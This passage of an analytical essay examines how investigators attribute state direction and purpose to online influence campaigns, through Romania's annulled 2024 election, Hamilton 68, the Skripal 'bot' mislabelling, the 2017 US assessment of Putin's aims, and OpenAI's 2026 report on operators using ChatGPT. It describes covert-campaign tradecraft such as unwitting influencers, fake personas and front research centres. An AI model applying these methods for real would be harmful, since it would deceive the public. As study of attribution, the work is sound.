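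The ministry called the campaign "identical" to one Russia had run in Ukraine before the invasion. Both used small influencers who did not know the real client, gave them detailed instructions and deleted online traces afterwards. But the one in Ukraine began with an anonymous administrator on Telegram and paid $17 per item, while the one in Romania used a marketplace and paid by audience size. Advertisers also hire small influencers and send them detailed instructions, so those similarities are weak evidence of Russian involvement.

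In December 2024, journalists at Snoop.ro reported that the centre-right National Liberal Party had paid for such a campaign. According to *Romanian centre-right party's TikTok campaign used for far-right win* (Kroet, 2024), which summarises their findings, the agency Kensington Communication picked some 130 influencers to make videos about a future president's qualities, and the campaign ended up helping Georgescu. The number and subject closely match the ministry's description. If this was the same campaign, the ministry had seen a Russian method in advertising that a Romanian party had bought.

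Some journalists then went too far in clearing Russia. Cenusa (2024), in *Romanian liberals orchestrated Georgescu campaign funding, investigation reveals*, wrote that the tax authorities' investigation had "exonerated the Kremlin". The party's payment may explain the 130 influencers, but it does not explain the 25,000 accounts, Peșchir's money or the comments that turned general videos into support for Georgescu. His supporters or a foreign service could have hijacked the party's campaign.

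The services' notes are also hard to reconcile on timing. The Romanian Intelligence Service wrote in *Note No. 1 to the Romanian Supreme Council for National Defense* (2024) that a coordinated campaign, amplified two weeks before polling day, had secured Georgescu's first-round victory. The ministry found no artificial amplification on TikTok up to 24 November, the day of the vote, and dated the surge of hundreds of millions of views to after 25 November. The agency may have meant coordinated posting rather than inflated view counts, but views after the vote could not have affected the first-round result.

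News coverage tied the ruling to Russia more closely than the court's formal reasoning did. Kliment (2024), in *In historic first, an EU country annuls an election*, reported that the court had cited evidence of a campaign orchestrated by a state "widely understood to be the Kremlin". Two years later, President Nicușor Dan said in Brussels that the annulment was not legally based on Russian interference, then clarified within hours that Moscow had nonetheless tried to manipulate the election. Elbers (2026), in *2024*, reports that the presidency gave the court's grounds as non-transparent promotion on social media, unmarked electoral advertising and breaches of campaign finance rules. A court could establish all three without knowing whether a foreign government was involved. Whether they justified cancelling a national election is still legally disputed.

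In 2025 VSquare found that nobody had yet proved the Russian influence that the intelligence agency had suggested. The criminal cases since then have not settled the matter. *Parchetul General confirmă că a deschis un dosar penal* (Marin, 2026) reports that prosecutors opened a case about the annulment itself in July 2026, after 600 complaints. The case concerns the events and does not yet target any suspect. Mediafax's *The trial of Călin Georgescu and Horațiu Potra begins* (2026) covers a trial that opened in September, in which prosecutors accuse Georgescu and a mercenary leader of planning to turn protests violent after the annulment. The public would not learn from a conviction who ran the TikTok accounts before the vote.

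The missing evidence may exist in classified files. The presidency had been preparing a report on the annulment and on Russian influence, but Dan has suggested dropping the annulment and reviewing Russian influence over the past decade instead. On 6 December 2026, the second anniversary of the ruling, Digi24's *Doi ani de la anularea alegerilor prezidențiale din 2024 și niciun raport* (2026) noted that no report had appeared.

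## Agreement with a state's message

When investigators have no contract or instruction as evidence, as in Romania, they often rely on what the accounts say. Alignment is agreement between what an account says and what a state says, whatever the reason for it. For example, a foreign government might announce that the container port will raise taxes, and four people might post the same sentence that evening.

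- **Coincidence:** A pensioner has worked it out from the council's budget and never heard the announcement.
- **Conviction:** A retired sailor admires the foreign government and repeats whatever its embassy posts, though nobody has asked him to.
- **Money:** The owner of a gossip page has noticed that posts about taxes get clicks, and he earns a little from the advertisements beside them.
- **Orders:** An employee of a marketing firm is working through a script that the foreign government has paid for.

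Only the employee is acting under state direction. The page owner would be too if the government, rather than his advertisers, paid him to post. The four posts are identical, so nobody could tell these people apart by reading them.

### How Hamilton 68 chose its accounts

In August 2017 the Alliance for Securing Democracy, a project of the German Marshall Fund, opened a website called Hamilton 68. It showed which hashtags, topics and links 600 Twitter accounts were posting most. In its launch announcement, *Hamilton 68*, the Alliance linked these accounts to "Russian influence activities online" and said that Russia controlled some of them directly, while others repeated Russian themes "on their own initiative". The Alliance never published the list of accounts.

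*The Methodology of the Hamilton 68 Dashboard*, which the Alliance published soon after the launch, explains how its researchers built the list. They started from three networks:

1. users centrally involved in spreading disinformation in step with the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik;
2. a network that they found among the followers of openly pro-Russian users;
3. accounts that seemed to use automation to boost others connected with Russian influence.

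Each network contained thousands of accounts, so the researchers scored them by algorithm. Their most advanced measure, "in-groupness", compared a user's interactions inside the network with those outside it. A high score meant an account closely resembled the ones the researchers had started from. The full calculation could take months, so they trained a machine-learning model to approximate it. They then combined samples from the three networks.

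An account could score highly without any connection to Russia. For example, a retired teacher in Ohio who opposed American wars in the Middle East and often retweeted openly pro-Russian users could have scored highly. The Alliance acknowledged this, describing three types of user on the list: accounts that the Russian government probably controlled, "patriotic" supporters with loose ties to it or none, and people whom the first two types had influenced. It did not estimate how many there were of each.

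The third type includes a claim about cause that the scores could not test. An algorithm can show that the teacher resembles pro-Russian users, but not that they changed her mind. J.M. Berger, who developed much of the method, wrote at the launch that some people sincerely share Russia's views and "came to those views through a different route", but the scores could not exclude them.

The Alliance for Securing Democracy said its list was at least 98% accurate, meaning that up to 12 accounts "may not be relevant". An account was relevant if it belonged in the network, whoever ran it. In 2017 the Alliance wrote that staff had "manually reviewed the final list" to remove noise, but in a 2023 reply to critics it wrote that the team "did not individually review or verify all accounts". Staff may have skimmed the list for obvious mistakes without investigating anyone, but a reader in 2017 would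 have assumed a more thorough check.

### From "linked" to "Russian bots"

At the launch, Berger said the researchers were not claiming that everyone on the list was "getting a paycheck from the Kremlin", according to Fortune's *This New Website Aims to Track Russian-Backed Propaganda on Twitter* (2017). Clint Watts, a former FBI agent and co-founder of the dashboard, was less careful in a radio interview about a campaign against the US national security adviser. He described monitoring what the network amplified and said, "That's where we pick up on the bots", according to WGLT's transcript, *Russian Bots Tweeting Calls To Fire McMaster, Former FBI Agent Says* (2017).

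Watts also said that so many of the top hashtags were those of Trump supporters because foreign operators must first "infiltrate the audience". Russian operators did do this, but a list that contained many Trump supporters would also produce many pro-Trump hashtags. Watts therefore treated evidence that the list might be wrong as further evidence of Russian cunning.

A subject could reach the top of the dashboard with few mentions. The Alliance reported in *A View from the Digital Trenches* that the accounts sent more than 26,000 tweets on 24 September 2017, when American football players were protesting during the national anthem. The day's leading hashtag, #TakeTheKnee, appeared 106 times, or about once every 250 tweets. The dashboard did not compare the accounts with the rest of Twitter, and the Alliance conceded that its data alone could not show whether the accounts were driving a conversation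 or mirroring it.

In January 2018, Twitter users used the hashtag #ReleaseTheMemo to call for the publication of a Republican memo about FBI surveillance. Two senior Democrats, Adam Schiff and Dianne Feinstein, wrote that the hashtag had received "the immediate attention and assistance" of accounts linked to Russian influence operations. Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote that "Russian agents have so eagerly manipulated innocent Americans", claiming both that a state directed the activity and that it affected the public. The Washington Times (2023) reports that Twitter staff had tried to warn his office against making this claim. The Alliance itself judged at the time that Russian-linked actors probably made up "a very, very small percentage" of engagement with the hashtag.

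About six months after the launch, the Alliance published *How to Interpret the Hamilton 68 Dashboard*. It wrote that the dashboard "does not 'track bots'", that some of the accounts belonged to real users, and that many were not in Russia. Watts told BuzzFeed in February that he was "not convinced on this bot thing".

### What Twitter found

Twitter could identify the accounts on the list from the dashboard's requests for data. After Elon Musk bought the company, he gave selected journalists access to internal documents. One of them, Matt Taibbi, made Twitter's findings public in January 2023 by publishing extracts as part of the "Twitter Files". The Daily Dot, which had run three stories based on the dashboard, reports that 36 of the 644 accounts on the list were registered in Russia.

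Fox News reported that in January 2018 Yoel Roth, then Twitter's head of trust and safety, complained in an email that Hamilton 68 wrongly branded "legitimate right-leaning accounts" as Russian bots. Roth also wrote that real people needed to know they had been labelled "Russian stooges without evidence or recourse". He wanted to publicly confront the Alliance for Securing Democracy, which ran Hamilton 68, but colleagues worried about its political connections and Twitter kept quiet.

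The Alliance replied that it had measured networks, not individuals, and had never determined that the accounts were Russian bots. That is partly right, since its written guidance was more careful than most of the press coverage, and it had declined to name accounts because it would not risk misattributing even one. But one of the three networks consisted of accounts it believed to be bots, and according to Racket News' *Hamilton 68*, the original page had a section headed "Content Tweeted by Bots and Trolls". Journalists who wrote "Russian bots" were therefore close to the website's own wording.

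Real Russian operators had also joined some of the campaigns. The Alliance found that at least 11 accounts run by the Internet Research Agency called for the national security adviser's dismissal on the day the dashboard opened. It also counted more than 5,000 mentions of #ReleaseTheMemo by accounts that Twitter later tied to foreign operations.

Twitter's count of 36 accounts run from Russia may be too low, because an operator in St Petersburg who poses as a Texan can register through an American address. The count also does not show that the other 608 accounts belonged to ordinary people. Taibbi described the list as "mostly full of ordinary Americans, Canadians, and British", but he identifies only a few of them in Twitter Files' *MOVE OVER, JAYSON BLAIR* (2023). DiResta, in *When Matt Taibbi Met Mike Benz*, accuses the Twitter Files writers of cherry-picking excerpts and even cutting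 emails in half. DiResta is not neutral, having worked at a company run by Jonathon Morgan, another of the dashboard's designers.

Even so, Twitter's finding seriously undermines the way the public understood the dashboard. The same list could be 98% accurate if "linked to Russia" meant that accounts resembled a pro-Russian network, and about 6% accurate if it meant that they were Russian. Some entries may not have met even the looser definition. One Twitter executive, who followed a British joke account on the list, could not remember it ever tweeting about Russia.

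The Alliance's defence of its data is also inconsistent. In 2018 it wrote that Ukraine, Russia and Syria were "rarely" the most discussed subjects on a given day, but in 2023 it wrote that the leading hashtags and phrases had been about them on almost every day.

In May 2023, The Washington Post corrected seven articles and a newsletter, conceding that it had wrongly implied that the Russian government or its agents controlled the accounts. Taibbi complained that the corrected articles still called them "Russia-linked". The Alliance had admitted in 2018 that "Russian-linked" was an imperfect description, because people who regularly promote Russian narratives "do not necessarily have links, per se, to Russia itself".

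### A British man mistaken for a Russian bot

In March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in the English city of Salisbury, and the British government blamed Russia. A suspected chemical attack in Syria followed in April. The Guardian's *Russia spread fake news via Twitter bots after Salisbury poisoning* (2018) reported that a government analysis had found an increase of up to 4,000% in propaganda from Russia-based accounts. The newspaper named two accounts as bots, @Ian56789 and @Partisangirl.

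The next day a British man called Ian appeared on Sky News and said that he ran the first account. The owner of the second posted a video of herself, and Twitter had already verified her identity. News Sniffer (2018), a site that records changes to news articles, shows that the Guardian replaced "bot" with "account" on 27 April. Government sources told Channel 4 that the accounts were not bots and that they had not described them as bots in their press briefing, only as suspicious and "part of a broader disinformation campaign". The weaker claim is still that both accounts were taking part in something organised, and Channel 4 reports no evidence for it.

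Specialists had made a similar mistake about Ian. In March, DFRLab's *#PutinAtWar* (2018) had listed reasons to suspect him. His profile picture showed a fashion model, his biography was inconsistent, and he often exchanged messages with pro-Kremlin users. On the day in 2015 when a gunman killed the Russian opposition politician Boris Nemtsov, Ian's blog had suggested that the CIA might be responsible. The Internet Research Agency had ordered its staff to blame anyone but the Kremlin that day. DFRLab did not decide whether Ian was a lone supporter or part of an organised effort, but thought the Nemtsov post suggested an organised effort.

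Other experts were more certain. VOA's *Disinfo News* reported their view that Ian was probably created by a Russian, based partly on his mixture of British and American spelling. Most of these clues showed only that he agreed with Russia or was eccentric. The Nemtsov post was better evidence, but a man who suspected the CIA of most things would have written it without instructions. After the interview, Ben Nimmo, who then worked at DFRLab, told VOA that Ian was a pro-Kremlin troll but "Not, as I suspected, a troll factory account."

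### Followers of Chinese diplomats

In May 2020 the US State Department's Global Engagement Center, which countered foreign propaganda, announced that it had found a network of inauthentic Twitter accounts promoting China's version of events in the pandemic. Lea Gabrielle, the center's head, called links to the Chinese Communist Party "highly probable", a term Directive 203 defines as a probability of 80–95%. Her evidence is in the transcript, *Briefing With Special Envoy Lea Gabrielle* (US State Department, 2020).

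Analysts examined the newest followers of 36 Chinese diplomatic accounts. Since March, the number of recently created accounts following them had risen from about 30 a day to more than 720. Nearly every diplomatic account shared at least one follower with every other. Two foreign ministry accounts shared 3,423 of their latest 10,000 followers. Most of the suspect accounts were opened during Beijing business hours.

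The surge of new accounts is a good reason to investigate, but the other clues are weaker. A single China scholar who followed all 36 diplomats would give every pair a shared follower. Taiwan, Singapore and the Philippines share Beijing's business hours. Interest in the two foreign ministry accounts could easily have risen for ordinary reasons in March 2020, when one Chinese spokesman tweeted that the American military might have brought the virus to China.

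Twitter examined more than 5,000 of the accounts and objected that many belonged to government bodies, non-governmental organisations and journalists. Some had even posted against China's positions. WISH-TV's *Twitter disputes State Department claims China coordinated coronavirus disinformation accounts* quotes the department's reply that this was a small sample from nearly 250,000 accounts, and that it was "not surprising that there are authentic accounts in any sample". That may be true, but the department did not estimate how many of the accounts were authentic. According to Twitter Files' *THREAD*, the list included accounts that followed "two or more" Chinese diplomats, among them Canadian officials and a CNN account. Following a diplomat is even weaker evidence than agreeing with one, since journalists do it for work.

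A month later, Twitter removed more than 170,000 accounts in an operation that it did attribute to Beijing. Some of the accounts had praised China's response to the virus. Twitter told reporters that this network was unrelated to the one the department had identified, according to DispatchLIVE's *Twitter takes down Beijing-backed coronavirus influence operation* (2020). The department was right that China was running such operations, but this did not show that the accounts on its list were part of them.

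### Is agreement enough for a warning?

Some people would warn readers about accounts like Ian's anyway, because a false claim about a chemical attack misleads its audience whether the author is a paid agent or a sincere crank, and a crank can reach a lot of people. al-bab's *How "Ian56" keeps the false flags flying on Twitter* (2018) cites an analysis of 58,733 tweets and retweets with the hashtag #FalseFlag, most of which concerned the Syrian attack. Ian's presence on Twitter accounted for 11,700 of them, or about 20%.

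States can also use independent voices to make their own claims look independent. Sputnik quoted Ian's tweets in an article about a documentary on Ukraine. In the 1980s the KGB planted a story that American scientists had created HIV. It chose an obscure Indian newspaper so that the story would not seem to come from Moscow. On this view, readers should know that a claim serves a hostile state even if nobody can prove that the speaker has an arrangement with that state.

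The argument is right about the harm, but it does not justify a warning based on agreement. Readers of Ian's tweets would have benefited from knowing that he had also claimed that Zionists funded Hitler to bring about the state of Israel. That claim bears on his reliability, and knowing about it would be just as useful if Russia had taken no interest in him. In the KGB case, the KGB planted the story, so the label would rest on that act. When Sputnik quotes a private person, a notice that the Russian state owns Sputnik is enough.

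A warning based on agreement also lets the hostile state decide who receives one. Russian operators took both sides in the arguments over the anthem protests and the FBI memo, so a consistent publisher would have had to warn about nearly everyone involved. A government could discredit a foreign protest movement just by praising it. According to a former Twitter employee's comment made public in 2023, a Global Engagement Center report on France treated membership of the yellow vests, a mass protest movement, as "Russia-aligned". Wakerell-Cruz reports the comment in a partisan outlet, from another selection of the Twitter Files, so the Center's full report might be more careful. If the comment is accurate, the report labelled people with a foreign state's name because of their domestic politics.

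A label for agreeing with a state's message marks an opinion, and a person who holds that opinion cannot disprove the label. Ian could show on television that he was not a bot, but someone whose views resemble Russia's could lose the label only by changing those views. Labels for conduct, such as using a false identity or hiding a payment, at least concern things the person did and could have done differently.

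Some claims are distinctive to one state, which makes them easier to trace. The UK Foreign Office counted 37 narratives about the Skripal poisoning from the Russian government and its media. When a fabricated claim from these sources spreads, a publisher could attach a note giving the date and outlet where it first appeared and the evidence against it. The publisher could use the same note whoever repeated the claim, without accusing anyone of working for the Russian government.

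The Alliance closed Hamilton 68 in December 2018 and replaced it with a dashboard that follows only official and state-backed accounts from Russia, China and Iran. Those accounts' government ties are public, so outsiders can check the list. The new site carries a warning that it would be "INCORRECT", without further analysis, to label anyone who appears on it as connected to state-backed propaganda.

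## Purpose inferred from what operators say and do

A pensioner who has read the council's budget and an employee paid to follow a script can post the same sentence about a port for different reasons. When a marketing firm does the posting, the employee, the manager and the client may each have a different purpose, so a claim about purpose has to specify whose purpose it is.

- **The post:** its author wants it to do something to readers, such as make residents angry enough to share it.
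- **The operator:** the firm wants something from running the accounts, such as a renewed contract.
- **The sponsor:** the client wants something for its money. The foreign government may want to stop the port, or only to own accounts with a large local following.

A newspaper that reports "a plot to stop the port" is making a claim about the sponsor, usually from evidence about the posts.

### Purpose, effect and benefit

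People often infer an operation's purpose from its effect (what it changes, intended or not) or its benefit (what somebody gains from it). Both inferences are weak.

The Burke Institute's operators built a website, a roster of borrowed experts and a sovereignty index, but few people saw their posts. OpenAI put the campaign at the lower end of Category 3 on the Breakout Scale, which rates from 1 to 6 how far an operation has spread beyond its own accounts. Jessica Brandt, who once ran the US intelligence agencies' centre on foreign influence, also calls the reach modest and the infrastructure substantial in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*. Judging the operators' aims by their effect would have understated those aims.

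Asking who gained can also point to the wrong sponsor. Snoop.ro reported that Romania's National Liberal Party paid for videos that ended up helping Georgescu. If that is right, an investigator who started from the beneficiary would have suspected Georgescu or Moscow and overlooked the party that paid.

Most controversies have many beneficiaries. If the council drops the container port, the rival port gains, and so do the foreign government, the beach hotels, the fishing crews who would have lost their moorings and the opposition on the council. Most of them did nothing to bring it about. Asking who benefits helps to list suspects and occasionally to rule one out. A company that would lose heavily without the port, for example, probably didn't pay for posts opposing it.

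### Ranking the evidence

The best evidence for a purpose fits few other purposes. By that test, the common kinds fall roughly into this order.

| Evidence | Example from the port | Purpose it bears on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders, contracts, internal reports | A contract asks the firm to delay the council's vote | Operator's, often the sponsor's | Writers flatter their superiors; orders may omit the reason |
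| Patterns of targeting | Accounts post to two wards with undecided councillors and stop after the vote | Operator's, sometimes the sponsor's | The audience may simply be cheap to reach |
| Content alone | Posts claim that the port will raise taxes | The post's | The same words suit many purposes |

Operators' documents rank first as evidence of purpose because their writers are trying to get work done or get paid, and do not expect the public to read them. Targeting ranks second because an operator that chooses one audience has to give up others. A firm that only wanted clicks would post wherever residents were angriest. If it concentrates on two wards where few people respond but the councillors are undecided, it is most likely trying to influence the vote. This order is only a rule of thumb, since a clear pattern of targeting is better evidence than a forged contract.

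### What Putin wanted in 2016

In January 2017 the US government published an assessment by the CIA, FBI and National Security Agency (NSA) of Russia's part in the 2016 presidential election. On conduct, the agencies judged that Vladimir Putin had ordered an influence campaign and that Russian military intelligence had stolen emails from Democrats and arranged their release. They also made judgements about what Putin wanted, and most of the serious criticism since then has concerned one of these, that he "aspired" to help Donald Trump win.

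The CIA's *Tradecraft Review of the 2016 Intelligence Community Assessment on Russian Election Interference* (2025), which Trump's CIA director, John Ratcliffe, ordered from the agency's analysts, examined the evidence for each goal that the assessment attributed to Putin.

| Goal | Evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Undermine public faith in the US democratic process | Multiple high-quality sources | High |
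| Denigrate Hillary Clinton and harm her potential presidency | Multiple high-quality sources | High |
| Help Trump win | One classified CIA report, public behaviour of Russian officials and state media, and an inference | CIA and FBI high, NSA moderate |

The first draft put all three goals into one finding. At a meeting on 19 December 2016, NSA analysts and a few others accepted high confidence for the first two but not for the third, so the drafters separated it. The reviewers wrote that the claim, once separated, "struggled to stand on its own".

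The classified report was the most direct evidence of Putin's wishes, and the argument over it was about the meaning of one clause. The House Intelligence Committee's *Majority Staff Report on the Intelligence Community Assessment* (2025) gives the wording, which describes Trump as the candidate whose victory Putin was counting on. Counting on a victory can mean hoping for it, expecting it or having made plans that depend on it, and only the first is plainly a purpose. A senior CIA officer remarked that "five people read it five ways". The reviewers went back to the raw intelligence and found that the drafters' reading fitted it best. They also thought the drafters should have been more open about the uncertain origin of the information on Putin's intentions.

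Without that report, the claim depended on the public behavior of Russian officials and state media and on the analysts' reasoning. Most analysts argued that in a two-person race, harming Clinton meant helping Trump. Harming her did improve his chances, but that doesn't show that his victory was the purpose. Most observers expected Clinton to win. If Putin did too, he could have attacked her in the same way to weaken her before she took office, without caring much about Trump. The reviewers called the analysts' logic "plausible and sensible" but said it was still an inference. They also found that the drafters had left out credible reports suggesting that Putin was more ambivalent about who won.

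Agency leaders then weakened the claim by using unverified evidence to support it. The FBI's leaders insisted on including the Steele dossier, a set of reports about Trump and Russia that a former British intelligence officer had compiled for Trump's opponents. The two heads of the CIA's Russia centre objected, but John Brennan, then the CIA's director, wanted it included. A summary went into an annex with a note that the conclusions did not depend on it, yet the main text cited the annex as a fourth reason to believe that Putin "aspired" to help Trump. On 30 December the same two officials urged Brennan to drop the "aspired" claim as weakly supported and unnecessary. They warned that including it would "open up a line of very politicized inquiry".

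### Whether the judgement was justified

The Senate Intelligence Committee, which had a Republican majority, reviewed the assessment in 2020 and found it coherent and well constructed. It considered the agencies' differing confidence levels justified, and analysts told it that nobody had pressured them politically. The CIA's reviewers sided with the NSA, because a single source, however credible, does not merit high confidence. They still called the whole assessment "defensible" and praised its sourcing, which totaled 173 intelligence reports.

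The House committee's Republican staff were harsher. They drafted their report in 2017 and finished it in 2020, but it stayed classified until July 2025. According to Pentchoukov (2025), they found most of the assessment's judgements sound but faulted the claims that Putin had "developed a clear preference" for Trump and aspired to help him. *How Obama Admin Turned ‘Unverifiable’ Report Into Russiagate Dynamite* (Sperry, 2025) quotes their view that the case relied on "one scant, unclear, and unverifiable fragment of a sentence" from a substandard report. The CIA's reviewers did not question that report's quality. Outsiders cannot settle this disagreement because they know almost nothing about the source.

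Brian Taylor, a political scientist at Syracuse University, defended the assessment by pointing out that the CIA review does not change any of the underlying evidence (Maxwell School, *Taylor Talks to AP About CIA Report Criticizing Investigation of Russia's Support*, 2025). That is true, but it does not answer the criticism that the evidence never justified high confidence.

Later evidence supports the claim. In *Think of the HPSCI Report as a Time Machine* (2025), a sharp attack on the House report, emptywheel grants that it is fair to ask whether the agencies had enough evidence in the first days of 2017, but points to the Senate committee's conclusion in August 2020 that Moscow had wanted to help Trump's campaign once he was the presumptive nominee. US prosecutors had also published an internal Internet Research Agency instruction from February 2016. It told staff to criticise Clinton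 and the other candidates, except Bernie Sanders and Trump, whom the agency supported.

An internal instruction is the best kind of evidence for an operator's purpose, but this one came from a contractor's office, so it is weaker evidence of what Putin wanted. Soon after the vote, the same contractor organised rallies in New York both for and against Trump, which fits the aim of discrediting American democracy better than the aim of helping him. The evidence that emerged after January 2017 probably makes it more likely that Putin wanted Trump to win. It does not justify the "high confidence" rating given in 2017, because a confidence rating describes the evidence analysts had at the time.

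Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, released the House report on 23 July 2025. Her office announced in *New Evidence Uncovers Obama-Directed Creation of False Intelligence Report* (ODNI, 2025) that the Obama administration had "manufactured" the assessment. The House staff had found most of its judgements sound, so their report does not support an accusation against the whole document. In a post that the Washington Examiner (2025) quotes, Gabbard also called it a lie that Russia "helped President Trump win". That claim is about effect, whereas the agencies had judged what Putin wanted and did not estimate whether he changed the result.

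The critics have a stronger case about how the agencies wrote the assessment. The main drafters had less than a week to write it. One working day before the analysts met to review the draft, Brennan told the CIA's staff that the agency heads had a "strong consensus" on Russia's intent. The agency heads also excluded the Defense Intelligence Agency and the State Department's intelligence bureau. However, the people the CIA interviewed consistently denied feeling pressure to reach a particular conclusion.

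People on both sides also guessed at their opponents' motives from timing. The CIA's reviewers thought the rush to publish before Trump took office raised questions about the Obama White House. House Intelligence Committee Democrats, in their *Response to DNI Gabbard’s Claims on Russian Election Interference in 2016* (2025), accused Gabbard of trying to distract from criticism over the Jeffrey Epstein files. Either suspicion may be right, but timing is weak evidence of motive.

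The argument has since reached a grand jury. ABC News' *Ex-CIA Director John Brennan issued subpoena in Trump "grand conspiracy" investigation* (2026) covers a Justice Department inquiry into whether former officials conspired against Trump. In September, Deese (2026) reported in *John Brennan likely to face prosecution in two cases* that Brennan's lawyers expected charges in two investigations. A trial might establish whether officials were honest about how they wrote the assessment, but not what Putin wanted.

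### Work reports written with ChatGPT

Investigators rarely obtain a sponsor's own account of its aims, but AI companies now sometimes see operators describe their work to their superiors. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, covers two such groups. OpenAI named the Russian one "Dark Clark" after a fake persona, Mia Clark. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the Russian group mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, and OpenAI mostly did not see them use it to create campaign material.

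OpenAI judged that many of the operators' activities in several Latin American countries "appeared" aimed at damaging Ukraine's reputation, and some at influencing politics, especially in Argentina and Bolivia. In one report, the operators claimed that in May 2026 they had posed as the education authority in Lima, Peru, and emailed schools telling them to hold events about Ukraine. The events were to feature Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. Without the report, an investigator might have seen only a school that had chosen to feature a controversial historical figure.

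A Peruvian news outlet did report on such an event at a school. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), a Polish article about it then led a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament to suggest barring Bandera's supporters from entering the country. Because a politician had responded, OpenAI rated the operation Category 5 on the Breakout Scale, its highest rating until then. OpenAI accepted that the fake email prompted the event, but the only evidence NPR cites for this is the operators' own reports.

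Those reports are a poor guide to success. OpenAI found that the operators had taken credit for events they had nothing to do with, and warned that their claims of impact "cannot be taken at face value". They had reason to exaggerate, since a superior who pays for influence abroad cannot easily check whether a news story would have appeared anyway. Operators can also present a failure as a success. In an earlier Iranian case that OpenAI (2024) described, a user asked ChatGPT for an article arguing that Microsoft's exposure of the operation proved how effective Iranian cyber operations were.

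A boast can still be good evidence of purpose. Operators who want to impress their superiors will claim the results those superiors value, so if they keep reporting quarrels between Poles and Ukrainians, their superiors probably wanted such quarrels. The inference is weaker for any single event. The operators may have hoped only for a scandal in Peru and, when a Polish politician reacted, written as if they had planned that reaction. Ruling this out would take evidence from before the event, such as a dated instruction, rather than a report written afterwards. OpenAI found similar work reports in the data-centre campaign, which need the same caution.

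False claims of credit also make it harder to identify the operators. They claimed two things that others had already linked to Politology, a Russian influence network with roots in Yevgeny Prigozhin's organisation: a fabricated story that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had bought Cartier collars for his dogs, and anti-Milei graffiti in Buenos Aires. If the claims were true, the operators probably belonged to Politology. If they were false, they show only that the operators had followed the news. Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*, notes that the operators had also repeatedly asked ChatGPT about Politology, and that OpenAI could not determine whether the same organisation was behind both operations.

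Some retellings were more definite than OpenAI, which had named no organisation and had written only of what the activity "appeared" to be for. Radio Svoboda's summary of Дубровский's *"Темная Кларк" Кремля*, a Russian-language article, attributed the operation to Russia's "special services" and said they wanted to set Ukraine and Latin America against each other. The attribution to the special services depends on the operators belonging to Politology and on Russia's foreign intelligence service running Politology. Journalists at Forbidden Stories reported the second link in February 2026, based on leaked documents.

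### A commercial operator and an unknown client

The Iranian group placed almost 100 articles, mostly about the conflict between the US and Iran, under the names of seven invented authors. It used ChatGPT to polish the articles and write pitches to editors. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the articles appeared in about a dozen mostly small and medium-sized outlets, at least one of which had nearly two million Facebook followers. The group also produced social media comments, which drew little attention. OpenAI rated the articles Category 4 and the comments Category 2.

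OpenAI thought the group looked like a business paid to run the campaign for somebody else, but could not identify it. If so, the operators' purpose was to earn a fee, and nobody has established the client's purpose. The choice of outlets suggests that somebody wanted to reach readers who follow foreign affairs. The client might have been part of the Iranian government or a private backer with strong views about the war. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026), an AFP report, presented both cases as examples of "state actors" exploiting AI, although OpenAI had not named a state agency in either.

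### Staff who did not know their employer

The Russian operators also ran the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America and on India's relations with the region. Posing as Mia Clark, they hired local researchers, paid their salaries and directed their work. The center published more than 60 articles, many of them original research. OpenAI concluded that the staff had done the research in good faith, without knowing they were working for a Russian group. The false name supports this, because the operators would have had little reason to use it with people who already knew.

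The people involved in one of these articles may each have wanted something different. A researcher who interviewed an expert on Indian migration probably wanted to do decent work and get paid. The operators apparently wanted a respectable front, as Prigozhin's Internet Research Agency did when it ran a supposedly independent news outlet in 2020. OpenAI did not establish what the sponsor wanted from the center. The sponsor may have planned to slip a few hostile articles in among the honest ones later, or valued the access to local experts.

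An investigator would have learned almost nothing about this from reading the research. Interviewing the staff might have misled the investigator, because they would have sincerely denied working for Russia. But the staff might still have had useful evidence, such as Mia Clark's instructions and the records of who paid them.

OpenAI's evidence supports a label stating that people in Russia secretly controlled the center. Calling the center's researchers Russian propagandists would attribute to them a purpose they did not have, and could keep them from getting their next job.

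## Purpose inferred from text by language models

Nobody could have learned from the Social Research Center's articles that people in Russia were paying for them. A language model asked to infer an author's purpose from an article alone has the same problem. It can use only the words, including any appeal to readers and the choice of whom to blame, and what it learned in training about who usually writes such things. It has no contract, login records or list of intended readers, and it can't check whether the author believes the article.

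Some purposes are clear from the text. In *Uncovering Agendas*, Katsios, Sa and colleagues (2024) sorted tweets about the 2022 French presidential election by what they urged readers to do, such as vote, protest peacefully or use violence. Two annotators agreed on 97.5% of the labels, although software had already proposed a label for each tweet, which makes agreement easier. A tweet that tells people to vote leaves little doubt about what its author wants them to do, but it doesn't reveal why the author wants it.

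Liu, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *PropaInsight*, gave models the harder task of describing the intent behind a whole article in their own words. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.85 to 0.88 on BertScore, which measures how close two texts are in meaning and gives 1 to a perfect match. But two descriptions can be close in meaning and still give different purposes, as with "the author wants to stop the port" and "the author wants residents to distrust the council over the port". Only one annotator worked on each reference answer, so it is unknown how often a second would have agreed. In two of the three data sets, GPT-4 had written the articles to fit an intent chosen in advance, so the right answer was known, but a real operator may try harder to hide their intent.

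*Clustering Document Parts* (2024) rejects this approach for influence campaigns, arguing that a campaign "cannot possibly be inferred from a single document". A classifier trained on past campaigns would at best learn their key words and then flag anyone who wrote about the same themes.

### The MALINT experiment

The most detailed recent test appears in *MALicious INTent Dataset and Inoculating LLMs for Enhanced Disinformation Detection* (Modzelewski, Sosnowski and colleagues, 2026). Its data set, MALINT, contains 1,600 English news articles from about 50 sources. Annotators trained by fact-checkers first decided whether each article was credible or disinformation, without seeing how experts had rated its source. They then marked each disinformation article with any of five malicious intents that seemed to apply.

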